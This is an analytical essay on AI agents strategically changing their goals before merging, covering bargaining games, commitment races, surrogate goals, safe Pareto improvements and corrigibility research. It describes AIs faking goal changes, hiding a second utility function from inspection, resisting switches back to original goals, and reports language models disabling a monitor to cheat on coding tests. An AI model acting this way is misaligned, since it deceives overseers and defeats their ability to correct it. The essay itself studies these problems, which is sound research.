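This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each agent wants to be the only one that insists. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that expects the other to insist does better to give way. If neither can see what the other is doing, in one equilibrium each insists with a probability of about 30%. The talks then fail about 9% of the time, and each agent expects 6.30, which is less than 7.07.

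The total loss also depends on the successor being unable to use a lottery. A coin toss between 80-20 and 20-80 would give each modified agent an even chance of getting what it insists on. The toss would be worth 6.71 to each agent under its original function.

In practice, agents may be tough to different degrees, and a tougher stance may make a breakdown in bargaining more likely but not certain. The economist Rasmusen models splitting a pie this way and finds that this tends to make the shares more equal, because the agent with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. At an 80-20 split, A would lose 8.94 units of utility from a breakdown and B only 4.47.

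### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents which care only about consequences may race each other to make commitments like this. Such agents will threaten others when they benefit from it and give in to credible threats, however unfair, so whichever commits first can largely control the other. An AI may be able to commit easily by changing its own code.

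Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier. An agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little, although both would be better off if they thought for longer beforehand.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies but disagree slightly about what bullying is. One thinks bullying means demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. If A's function is √x and B values every unit equally, the Nash solution gives A's goal 33.3 units and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 38.2. The two agents would then disagree about only 4.9 units, and a war could destroy far more than that.

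Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing such disasters, though he doesn't claim that they are the default. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), at first proposed that an agent could resist the pressure by waiting to simulate the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, an update reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is that the proposal might stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating, as when one agent insists on 55 units and the other on 50.

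Whether A should change its goals before B does depends on the merger rule. In Gómez's game with unrestricted functions, whichever agent can credibly commit first chooses the split, so A could get almost 75 units. With a raw sum, A would rather go last, because it could then pick a larger multiplier than B's. In the prisoner's dilemma with the 99-unit thresholds, the order makes no difference, since each agent does best by changing its goals, whatever the other has done.

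### Does a coming merger reward building weapons?

Agents can also prepare for a merger by becoming more dangerous. In the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one participant argues that if a war with a paperclip-making AI would destroy X resources, it is better to merge with it and use X/2 to make paperclips. A second objects that this rewards the paperclip AI for making itself harder to defeat, so it will build weapons and start an arms race. The first replies that the AI doesn't need to build anything, because both agents will already account for a possible arms race or war, and the resources each would consume, when they bargain.

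The 100-unit example shows what each of them means. Suppose that if the talks fail, A and B fight with even chances and destroy 20 units. A could spend 4 units on weapons that raise its chance of winning to 60%. If Nash's rule counts only weapons that already exist, A gains by building its weapons, because its goal then gets about 57 of the remaining 96 units and B's gets about 39. But if the rule also counts what would happen after a breakdown, including A building the weapons then, A's goal gets about 59 of the full 100 units and B's gets 41. Both get more than if A had built the weapons.

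If B can build the same weapons and the rule again counts only existing weapons, both agents arm. Their chances are then even again, and each goal gets 46 units instead of 50.

The second participant still worries that an agent may exaggerate its strength, as another commenter thinks North Korea did with wooden missiles at a parade. The first participant suggests that B could promise A a larger share if A proves that it has a hidden advantage. Others answer that revealing that an advantage exists may weaken it, and that a neutral judge of both sides' secrets would have to be something like the merged AI. So the reply about bargaining terms is right in principle, but it works only if the bargain counts weapons that an agent could build and the other side can identify them. If only a finished weapon would convince the other side, a coming merger rewards building it.

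### Would competition make all agents want the same thing?

With many agents, the pressure to change goals might be much greater. Miller and colleagues argue that fierce competition could push artificial general intelligences towards nearly the same utility function, devoted almost entirely to influencing other agents. They compare this to a city in a famine. A villain offers to free 70% of the people from ever needing food, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. Unless the people coordinate, nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death.

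In their model, each agent puts a fraction p of its utility function's weight on influencing others and the rest on its other goals. A higher p brings in more resources. If agents barely get enough to survive, those with a lower p die out, and p approaches 1. The argument has four assumptions:

- Many agents compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An agent that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
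- All of them have the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

Mergers weaken the first assumption, because each one leaves fewer competitors. If a society of AIs merged until only one remained, as Dai suggests might happen, competition would end. But agents could still compete fiercely before then, for instance over which of them get to merge on good terms.

The second claim is false for most of the mergers above, because an agent that bargains slightly worse gets only a slightly smaller share. It is nearly true when the successor maximizes a weighted sum of two linear functions, because the agent with the higher weight then gets everything, even if the difference in weights is small.

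Miller and colleagues defend the third by suggesting that useful knowledge may have a limit, which all agents would eventually reach. Until then, an agent with better technology could keep more of its original goals.

The fourth is the hardest to reconcile with a merger, because merging is a way to coordinate. Agents that can agree on a joint successor might also agree to limit p. Miller and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that agreements are more stable if agents can see each other's utility functions. But an agent could still cheat by making a change that only one neighbour can observe. They add that convergence might undermine itself, because agents with more goals in common could coordinate more easily.

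Even with all four assumptions, there may be no single best function. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, the population could settle into a mixture of the two, as in the game of Chicken. Miller and colleagues therefore present convergence only as a possibility.

Competition may also stop well short of p = 1 if distortion has a cost. Heifetz and colleagues studied populations in which agents with higher true earnings become more common. In their production example, the whole population converges on one bias. With the numbers above, every agent ends up acting as if the 14 were about 15.8, because any further overconfidence would cost an agent more than it gained from its rival's retreat. These agents share a distortion but still act mostly on their true earnings.

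## What the other agent can see, and how it can remove the incentive

A change of goals helps A only if something outside A responds to it. Miller and colleagues list three conditions that they think account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

- The AI expects to do better, as measured by its old function, if it changes.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
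- Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

They think the expectation of doing better is probably enough by itself, but that an agent will usually have it only when the other two conditions hold. An AI that quickly became by far the most powerful agent wouldn't need to care how others treated it, so it would probably keep its goals. If nobody could see an AI's goals, others would treat it the same way whatever it wanted.

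In a merger, as with the sealed files, the builder may be the only observer. B can still lose units because of what A's file contains. To prevent this, B has to find out how A got its present goals, or choose a merger in which those goals make no difference.

Miller and colleagues describe several ways a utility function might become visible. An AI could show others its code. A group of AIs that wanted to keep the rest of their programming private could all let a program examine their code and reveal only their utility functions. An AI that does neither still reveals some of its goals through its choices, unless it sometimes acts against its own interests to mislead observers.

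### Lying, committing and delegating

A would do best by its original function if it convinced the builder that it had changed without actually changing. Miller and colleagues make the same point about AIs in general. In their paper's opening story, a paperclip-making AI considers pretending to care about its programmers but calculates that they would be too likely to catch it.

In the 100-unit example, even a small chance of being caught makes lying worse for A than really changing. Under Nash's rule, a completed merger is worth 8.16 to A whether it adopts the function x or successfully pretends to. As before, there is a 10% chance that the merger collapses and A must choose between 40 units and the gamble. If A has really changed, it will take the gamble, so changing is worth 0.9 × 8.16 + 0.1 × 5, or about 7.8. If A is only pretending, it will take the 40 units. If there is also a chance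 p that B catches A lying and walks out, leaving A with nothing, lying is worth 0.9 × 8.16 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × 6.32. This is more than changing is worth only if p is below about 1.8%.

A could also keep √x and commit to a policy, such as refusing any merger that gives its goal less than 66.7 units. If A and B are bargaining over shares, this could work just as well as changing its goals, and it wouldn't alter A's attitude to other gambles. But the commitment has no effect if a builder ignores A's demands and calculates the split from A's utility function.

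A third possibility is to send a delegate with different goals. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can gain by bargaining through an agent whose incentives differ from their own. An insurance company can make a more convincing threat to take a small claim to court than the driver it insures can, because the company has to consider its reputation with later claimants.

A could similarly build a delegate that values its share at x, give it all of A's resources, and let it merge with B. But B should check whether A can still overrule the delegate. If A can, A's function still controls the resources, and B can insist on using it. If A can't, it has given up control as completely as if it had rewritten itself. The only difference is that an agent with A's old goals still exists, without any resources.

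A therefore needs to actually change its goals only if the builder reads them directly and would probably notice a fake. Otherwise, A gives up less by lying when detection is unlikely, or by making a commitment when the outcome depends on its demands.

### Goals that others can see only some of the time

Economists have studied how visibility affects preferences when evolution, rather than deliberate choice, shapes them. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models a population whose members meet in random pairs and play a game. Each member acts on its own preferences, but its evolutionary success depends on the game's actual payoffs, which may differ from those preferences. Members may see each other's preferences always, never, or with some probability in between.

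If players always see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs, and every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching alone, is stable. Mutual betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore stable in this second case, even though both players would be better off cooperating.

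*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends this to games between members of different populations, and finds that any positive chance of seeing the other player's preferences can destabilise mutual betrayal. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that two cooperators get 3 each, two betrayers get 2 each, and a lone betrayer gets 4 while its victim gets 1. Most players always betray. A few newcomers also betray, except that they cooperate when they recognise another newcomer. If each recognises the other with an independent probability of p, a newcomer that meets another newcomer expects

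3p² + (4 + 1)p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p

Against anyone else, a newcomer gets 2, just as the others do. The newcomers therefore have an advantage even if p is 1%. But cooperation isn't stable at such low probabilities either. When preferences are almost invisible, no outcome in which everyone plays a fixed strategy is stable in this game.

In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2019) conclude from the wider literature that evolution favours pure self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, evolution destabilises pure self-interest in almost all games.

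These results are about populations that discard unsuccessful preferences over many generations, whereas A may merge only once. They still suggest that making goals slightly harder to see won't remove the incentive to change them. Suppose the builder has a probability q of reading A's real function and otherwise assumes it is √x. With the same 10% chance of collapse, A gains 0.98q and loses 0.13 by adopting x, so it should change if q is above about 13%.

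### Why looking readable is not enough

If B will merge only with agents whose goals it can read, A has a reason to make itself readable. But A has a stronger reason to make B wrongly believe it can read A's goals, because A would then get the merger without giving up anything.

Suppose B understands all of A's code except a few obscure parts, and estimates a 90% chance that the function A displays really controls A. If A could hide a second function in the obscure parts without changing what B sees, B would give the same estimate and merge on the same terms, so A would lose nothing by hiding it. However high B's estimate is, the inspection deters A only if its result would be different when A is hiding something.

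Miller and colleagues expect many AIs to respond by adopting utility functions that others can easily verify and by looking for ways to prove that a change is real. B would also have to check that A hasn't arranged to change back later.

A commenter in *Self-modification as a game theory problem* points out that an AI can inspect a successor it builds itself much more closely than an agent it didn't build, because it can construct the successor inside a simulated world and examine its workings in detail. B has no such advantage with A, which is already built. B could run a copy of A in a simulation and offer it gambles, which might expose a lie. But if A has really adopted x, it will pass every such test.

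### Countermeasures

To remove A's incentive, B has to make sure that A gets no more by adopting a new function than by keeping its original one. A would then keep √x, because changing would have a downside and no benefit.

#### Inspecting A's history

B could look at how A behaved before A knew about the merger. Suppose A values x units at x to the power of a, where a is 0.5 for its original function and 1 for a straight line. B doesn't know a, but finds a reliable record of A choosing a guaranteed 40 units over an even chance of 100 or nothing. A would choose that only if a were below about 0.76, so A can no longer claim that its original function was a straight line.

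A could still adopt x^0.75, which is consistent with the record. Under Nash's rule, it would get 60 units, worth 7.75, compared with 66.7 units if B had no record. If B also knew that A had once chosen a certain 30 units over the same gamble, the exponent a would have to be below about 0.58, and A could get no more than about 54 units. Each well-chosen record reduces how much A can gain, but A can usually still gain something.

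This method needs records that A can't alter. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the AI can't fully trust its own memory, because its past self might have planted false memories. Records kept by others are better evidence. A program that reveals only an AI's present utility function would not be enough, because B also needs to know the earlier one.

If A expects future partners to study its past, it can change its goals much earlier and build up a record that matches the new ones. It would then spend longer making choices that are worse as judged by √x. This loss might be greater than the gain from merging, but it would be small for an agent that rarely faces risky choices.

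A might also refuse to show its records. Miller and colleagues explain why silence often reveals what an agent is hiding, using the example of a defender whose castle may be strong or weak. If everyone knows that the defender can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so an attacker will take silence to mean that the castle is weak. In the same way, agents that had never changed their goals would publish their records, and B would become suspicious of any agent that didn't, even one that hadn't changed its goals but had never kept records.

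#### Using an earlier copy

B could ask the builder to take A's original function from a copy of A made before A knew about the merger, instead of trying to work it out. Nothing A did to itself afterwards would then affect the successor. This works only if someone other than A has kept the copy and can prove when it was made.

After changing its goals, A might well accept these terms. If it has adopted x, it prefers 50 units to none. But if it has adopted a function that assigns no value to getting fewer than 80 units, an even split is no better for it than a failed merger, and it has no reason to agree. B would therefore need to announce the policy before A changed its goals.

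The copy may also be too recent, because A might have expected to merge with some other agent eventually and changed its goals long before it heard of B. B could ask for an older copy, but A's designers may have given it a straight-line function from the start because they expected it to bargain. In that case, even the oldest copy would have the same function.

An old copy may also be wrong because A's goals developed as it learned more about the world, for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The builder would then create a successor with goals A no longer had.

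#### A strategy-proof rule

B could ignore A's past and propose a merger rule under which changing goals doesn't help. The fair lottery is one such rule, though it is worth less to both agents than an even split.

A has to agree to the rule, and whether it does depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. If A thinks that only it will change its goals, it will prefer a rule that it can exploit. If it expects both agents to adopt 99-unit thresholds under the range-normalised sum, it will expect a result worth only about 5 to 5.5 to each of them, so it would lose little or nothing by accepting the lottery. B would therefore find it easier to get A's agreement if A knew that B could change its own goals too.

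#### Fixing the division

The agents could also sign a contract for a fixed even split instead of combining their values. The successor would use A's 50 units according to A's function and B's 50 according to B's. If A adopted another function before the merger, the only effect might be that the successor would use A's units badly by the standard of A's original function.

Another advantage of such a contract is that others can count units to check whether the successor keeps to it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments of this sort, where anyone who observes the players' behaviour can detect a broken promise. One example is disarmament, in which a player promises not to take certain actions.

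A fixed division can be wasteful when there is more than one good. In the earlier example with energy and metal, halving both goods is worth 150 to each agent, compared with 200 if each takes the good it prefers. To choose the better division, the builder has to know which good each agent prefers, and A may then gain by changing its preferences.

Dividing resources can't settle some disagreements. If A wants a particular forest left standing and B wants it cut down, giving each 50 units of something else won't resolve it. A and B also have to agree on the shares. A contract prevents A from gaining through the builder's calculation, but A could still make itself a tougher negotiator before discussing the contract.

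### Refusing to reward the change

B could announce that it will give no weight to goals that another agent has adopted for bargaining. But B may not want to carry this out. Suppose A has already replaced √x with x, can't change back, and will accept only the Nash split for its new function. B can merge and get 33.3 units, worth 5.77, or refuse and get nothing. If B chooses the best action available at that point, it will merge. A can predict this, so the announcement won't deter A.

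Some decision theories recommend choosing differently. Under updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what situation it was in. Under functional decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent similarly takes into account that others may have predicted its decision by working through the same reasoning. Here, both kinds of agent would consider how B's policy affects whether A changes its goals. Miller and colleagues say that the choice of decision theory probably matters for problems such as blackmail, but they don't pursue the question.

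Suppose B always merges on the terms that the Nash rule gives. A then adopts x, and B gets 5.77. If B's policy is instead to refuse agents that have changed their goals, and A can see this, A keeps √x and B gets 7.07. B therefore does better with a policy of refusing if it chooses as if before A decides, although refusing would be the worse action if A had already changed.

But some agents may change their goals whatever B's policy is, perhaps because they can't see it. If the proportion of such agents is e, refusing is worth 7.07 × (1 − e) to B on average, which is more than 5.77 only if e is below about 18%. An updateless agent therefore refuses only if enough other agents would respond to its policy, not because it disapproves of strategic changes. So B's ability to show A how B makes decisions matters as much as B's ability to read A.

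B can remove A's incentive to change by refusing only some of the time. If B merges with a modified A 86% of the time and walks away otherwise, adopting x is worth 0.86 × 8.16 = 7.02 to A, slightly less than the 7.07 it would get by keeping its goals. B would still get an average of 4.96 from agents that had changed anyway, so the policy beats always merging as long as e is below about 62%. But B would actually have to be willing to lose everything in 14% of its encounters with modified agents.

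A could use the same reasoning. If A committed to changing its goals whatever B did, and B could see this, B would do better to give in. Each agent would then want the other to adapt, which leads back to the commitment race.

#### Strategic and innocent changes

B also has to decide which changes to punish. An agent that valued every unit equally from the start has the same function as an A that adopted x last week, and Nash's rule gives either of them 66.7 units against B. If B can't tell them apart, it has to reward both or punish both, and punishing both means sometimes losing a merger with an agent that never changed its goals.

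Looking for A's motive may not help. A could have changed its goals for several reasons, including the merger. It could also delete its memory of the decision, or it could deliberately put itself in a situation that it expected to change its goals in a useful way, and then say truthfully that it had never rewritten them.

Miller and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for an AI that wants never to give in to blackmail. Someone who won't accept less than $80 of a shared $100 seems close to a blackmailer. But it is hard to say exactly how this person differs from someone who insists on $50, or from a café that won't hand over a $3.95 coffee without payment.

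B can avoid judging motives by disregarding every change made after a certain date. This is the same as using an earlier copy, so B would also disregard innocent changes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often agents change for innocent reasons and how much an outdated function would harm them.

### Changes that the other agent has no reason to resist

All these countermeasures assume that A's change harms B. This is true when the merger is certain and will divide all 100 units, because A can then gain units only if B loses them. But if the talks might fail or lead to a fight, a change of goals can reduce the damage without taking anything from B.

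One example is a surrogate goal, an idea that appears in Baumann's 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (cited in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, 2025). The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes an agent that designs its successor to care slightly more about a new goal than about the agent's own. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten the new goal.

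Suppose B threatens to destroy 20 of A's units unless A gives it 5. A modifies itself to care about a worthless rock slightly more than about those 20 units, and shows B the change. B now does better by threatening the rock instead. The modified A hands over the 5 units in the same circumstances as before, so B loses nothing. But if A refuses and B carries out the threat, B destroys only the rock, and the 20 units that matter to A's original goal survive.

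Miller and colleagues describe a less friendly version. A paperclip-making AI expects to meet enemies that will want to harm it, so it modifies itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips. Both this change and the surrogate goal give hostile agents a harmless target. But the surrogate goal lets B go on collecting the same payments, while the paperclip AI's enemies spend resources furthering its original goal.

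#### A conflict over a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalise this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, however the players would have played the original game. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or give way.

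Each country does better by sending an army, whatever the other does, so both representatives would send armies. If both then demanded the desert, there would be a devastating war. The countries can instead agree to send only their leaders, and instruct their representatives to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The table shows the payoffs to the two countries.

| | Both demand | One demands, the other gives way | Both give way |
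|---|---|---|---|
| Armies | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Leaders only, as the representatives value it | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Leaders only, as the countries value it | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs with or without armies, so they should make the same decisions. Only the result of a clash changes, and it improves for both countries. Neither country has to predict whether a clash will happen. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, where each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 with armies to 1 without them.

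Each country's instructions must depend on the other's. If Aliceland sent only its leader no matter what Bobbesia did, Bobbesia could send an army and take the desert.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also give an example in which only one player has to change its representative's goals. Two robots share a resource that the second controls. The first is tempted to steal, so the second restricts access, which makes both less productive. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and give it new utilities for the remaining choices that match its old ones. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access, and both owners benefit.

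#### Applying this to A and B

In the earlier game, each agent expected 6.30. A and B could each insist on 80 units, and the talks failed if both did. Now suppose that they agree to split the units evenly when both insist, but first modify themselves to bargain as if that outcome were still worth nothing. They insist as often as before, and each expects 6.92 by its original function.

If they agreed to the even split without modifying themselves, both would always insist, and each would get 7.07. An agent that was confident the other would give way would reject this agreement, because it would expect 8.94 from the original game. It would have no such reason to reject the version with modified goals, since it would still get 8.94 if the other did give way.

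A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* suggests something similar for two AIs that want to go to war. They could commit to accepting the result of a war fought in 1% of the universe, or of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the simulated version an example of renegotiation. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study renegotiation between programs that can respond to each other's code. If the programs' usual strategies would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs replace that outcome with one that is better for both.

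#### When changed goals are not enough

In the desert example, the representatives needed a harmless way to clash, which was to send leaders without armies. Many games have no such option. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an asymmetric version of Chicken in which changing the players' utility functions can't produce a safe improvement, but payments between the players can.

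They also tested the methods on random two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1. Methods that let players pay each other or give up some utility produced safe improvements substantially more often than changing utility functions did, and the average gains were larger. If the players also ruled out any action that some random mixture of other actions would always beat, improvements became 11.3% to 53.4% more common, depending on the method. Real conflicts may not resemble random games, so the comparison between methods is more informative than how often each one worked.

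Changed utility functions had one advantage over the other methods. When a game had several safe improvements, the players still had to choose one, and changed utility functions tended to make this bargaining problem easier.

#### Whether B would agree

Even if a change can't hurt B when A's demands stay the same, B may worry that A will demand more once conflict is less costly. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. It considers two conditions that B might impose:

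- **Participation independence.** A's demands are the same as they would be if B didn't take part in the arrangement.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** A's demands are the same as they would have been if A had known in advance that B wouldn't take part.

An agent can meet participation independence and still demand more because it expects B to take part. For example, it might choose to demand 60% whether or not B takes part, but might have chosen only 50% if it had known that B would refuse. The Center regards it as an open question which condition B should insist on.

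The order of A's decisions may therefore matter. If A adopts the surrogate goal first, it cares about the new target when it chooses its demands, so it has a reason not to provoke threats against that target. If A chooses its demands first, it knows that any threat will target something it doesn't yet care about. The Center suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

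The Center also plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements, first in conversations and later in negotiations between models that delegate to other models. So far it has found, anecdotally, that models are mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts involved, even with substantial background material.

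## Whether the original goal survives the change

A adopts new goals to help produce a successor. If the merger fails, A still has the new goals but gets no successor. Even if the merger succeeds, the successor may later change its own goals, and it won't use √x to decide whether to do so.

### If the merger never happens

Suppose A and B plan to merge under the range-normalised sum. B keeps its original function, and A considers adopting the 99-unit threshold. If something outside their control stops the merger, each agent keeps 36 units. Under A's original function, √x, these are worth 6. But the modified A has no use for them and may waste them, which would leave almost nothing of value under √x.

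Let q be the probability that the merger goes ahead. Adopting the threshold is better for A if

9.95q > 7.07q + 6(1 − q)

which is true if q is above about 68%.

Milder changes are safer. If A has adopted the straight line x, it will use its 36 units just as the original A would, unless it faces a risky choice. The last column of the table adds such a choice. After the merger falls through, someone offers A an even chance of 80 units or nothing in exchange for its 36 units. The original A declines, but an agent with either of the straight-line functions accepts, because the bet yields 40 units on average. All values in the table are calculated using √x.

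| Function A adopts | Merger goes ahead | Merger falls through | Falls through, and A is offered the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (no change) | 7.07 | 6 | 6 |
| x | 8.66 | 6 | 4.47 |
| a straight line up to 82.8 units, then flat | 9.10 | 6 | 4.47 |
| 1 if x is at least 99, otherwise 0 | 9.95 | 0 | 0 |

Without the bet, both straight-line functions beat √x no matter how unlikely the merger is. If A is sure to be offered the bet, x beats √x only if q is above about 49%, and the line that flattens at 82.8 beats √x only if q is above about 43%. The 99-unit threshold is the best of the four only if A is very confident of the merger. Even without the bet, it beats the flattened line only if q is above about 88%. A can improve its odds by waiting to change until the merger is nearly certain, provided nobody reads its function before then.

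The modified A may also complete a merger that the original A would have refused. Suppose B adopts the threshold too, and either agent can still back out and keep its 36 units. The merger is now a coin toss, worth at most 5.47 by √x, so the original A would back out and keep its 36 units, which are worth 6. But the modified A values 36 units at 0 and the coin toss at 0.5, so it merges. B merges for the same reason, though it would also have refused with its original goals.

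### Arranging to change back

A could try to insure itself by arranging to get √x back if the merger falls through. It would then use its 36 units well, and the change would be worth making at any value of q.

But A can return to √x only if its modified self allows it. Suppose the modified A sees a 1% chance of turning its 36 units into 99. By its adopted function, that chance is worth 0.01, while returning to √x and spending the 36 units on its goal is worth 0. It will therefore try to stop the return, even though by √x the chance is worth only 0.1 and the 36 units are worth 6. The usual argument that an agent will keep its goals now applies to the adopted function instead of the original one.

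Miller and colleagues consider an AI that hides a computer virus near its own code to restore its old utility function later. In their opening story, an AI that once cared only about paperclips has come to care about humanity as well. It suspects that its earlier self planted such a virus, uses a lot of computing power to search for it, and briefly considers destroying itself in case the search fails. Miller and colleagues expect many AIs to take precautions of this kind. Changing goals then takes more resources, and other agents trust the change less because the old goals might secretly return.

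A could instead tell B about the arrangement. If the mechanism can't carry over into the successor, B has little reason to fear it, because it restores A's original goals only if there is no merger. But by disclosing it, A also reveals that its present goals are temporary, which is what B was looking for when it inspected A's history.

#### Making the agent indifferent

Researchers have studied a similar problem in trying to design AIs that let people correct them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an AI with a button that switches it from one utility function to another. If the AI expects more utility with the button pressed, it has a reason to get someone to press it. If it expects less, it has a reason to keep it from being pressed. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a satisfactory switch would require the AI to want to preserve the switch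 without wanting to cause or prevent its use.

One proposal is to add a correction that makes the two cases equally good. For A, the button is the collapse of the merger. A would use the adopted function u′ if the merger went ahead, and u + f if it fell through, where

f = E[ u′ | the merger goes ahead ] − E[ u | the merger falls through ]

A now expects the same utility either way, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a collapse. But Soares and colleagues prove that until the switch happens, such an agent behaves exactly as if it were certain the switch would never happen. It will therefore accept an arbitrarily large loss in a collapse for an arbitrarily small gain in a merger. For example, A would disable the return mechanism if doing so made a successful merger slightly better as measured by u′.

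The same applies to anything A builds. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that writes software for heavy construction machinery and won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey the button. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, likewise finds that indifferent agents don't prepare for the instruction and may build subagents that ignore it.

The correction can also give A a reason to wreck a merger. Suppose the merger is equally likely to get A's goal 99 units or 50, and A can arrange for it to collapse whenever the result would be 50. Under the threshold function, the merger is worth 0.5 on average without this arrangement, but with it, any merger that goes ahead is worth 1. Under the correction, A gets the same credit if the merger collapses, so A makes the arrangement. Under √x, the arrangement lowers the expected value from 8.51 to 7.97, because A's goal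 gets 36 units instead of 50 when the merger collapses. Soares and colleagues make this point with a coin toss and an AI that builds a small arm to press its own button whenever the coin lands the wrong way.

An agent can accept one planned switch and still protect its goals from other changes. In the model of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent with this type of correction still avoids any other action that would materially change its reward function.

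#### A newer proposal

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims that nearly any goal can be rebuilt so that an agent accepts changes sent through an approved channel. The construction has four parts:

- The agent can refuse a change at no cost, so it has no reason to take costly steps to stop one from being sent.
- It scores each action by how well the original goal would do if the agent refused all changes, even if it actually accepts them.
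- It gets a small bonus for accepting.
- It cares only about its immediate score, which already includes a forecast of the future.

Hudson also tested a version of this on language models, using instructions alone. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when they were told to pursue the rebuilt goal. The experiment shows the models followed the instruction, but it doesn't test whether a system trained on such a goal would keep to it.

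A might use this method to make its adopted goals accept the return to √x. However, Hudson's proof that the rebuilt goal performs as well as the original assumes that an action has the same results whatever the agent's goals are. A merger breaks this assumption, as it broke the similar one in Everitt and colleagues' model. Hudson acknowledges that where the assumption fails, a goal may not be the best one to have even by its own standard. Hudson expects a failure to favour the rebuilt goal, because people will cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction, but B might not cooperate more readily with such an agent. A builder that reads A's function would also find the rebuilt goal instead of the plain threshold, and might produce a different successor.

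#### Leaving the decision to someone else

A could also avoid depending on its later self. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks.

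A could similarly leave its 36 units with a trustee, who would add them to the merger if it went ahead and otherwise spend them on A's original goal. The change would then be worth 9.95q + 6(1 − q), which is better than keeping √x whenever q is above zero. The trustee would have to refuse to return the units to the modified A, which would want to gamble with them. B would also have to trust the trustee to hand over the units if the merger went ahead.

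### Losing a goal one step at a time

A merger can go exactly as planned and still end badly for one of the original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI whose only goal is more paperclips and another whose only goal is more thumbtacks. To make their alliance binding, each changes its utility function to give half its weight to each item. Each AI expects the universe to end up with more of its favourite item as a result.

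The two allied AIs then unexpectedly meet a powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks but detests paperclips. It credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The allies calculate that the three could make so many thumbtacks together that the gain would outweigh having no paperclips. They agree, and the AI that originally wanted only paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them.

Some illustrative numbers show why each step looks right when the AI takes it.

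| What the AIs do | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay apart and never meet the third AI | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Form the alliance and never meet the third AI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Form the alliance, then fight the third AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Form the alliance, then adopt its goals | 0 | 90 | 45 |

The paperclip AI joins the alliance because 50 paperclips are better than 40. It then gives in to the third AI because, with equal weights, giving in scores 45 and fighting scores 20. Its original function would have ranked fighting higher, because fighting yields 20 paperclips and giving in yields none, but the AI no longer uses that function to choose.

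The first step might have been reasonable even if the AI had foreseen the danger. Suppose it had expected to meet the third AI with probability r, and that if they met while it was on its own, it would have resisted and ended up with 20 paperclips. The expected number of paperclips is then 50(1 − r) with the alliance and 40(1 − r) + 20r without it, so the alliance is better if r is below a third.

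A single merged successor would make the same mistake, from A's point of view. If A and B merge honestly under a raw sum, the successor's total is 14.14 at an even split. If a stranger offered B's goal more than 200 units on the condition that A's goal got none, the successor would accept, because its total would rise above √200, or 14.14.

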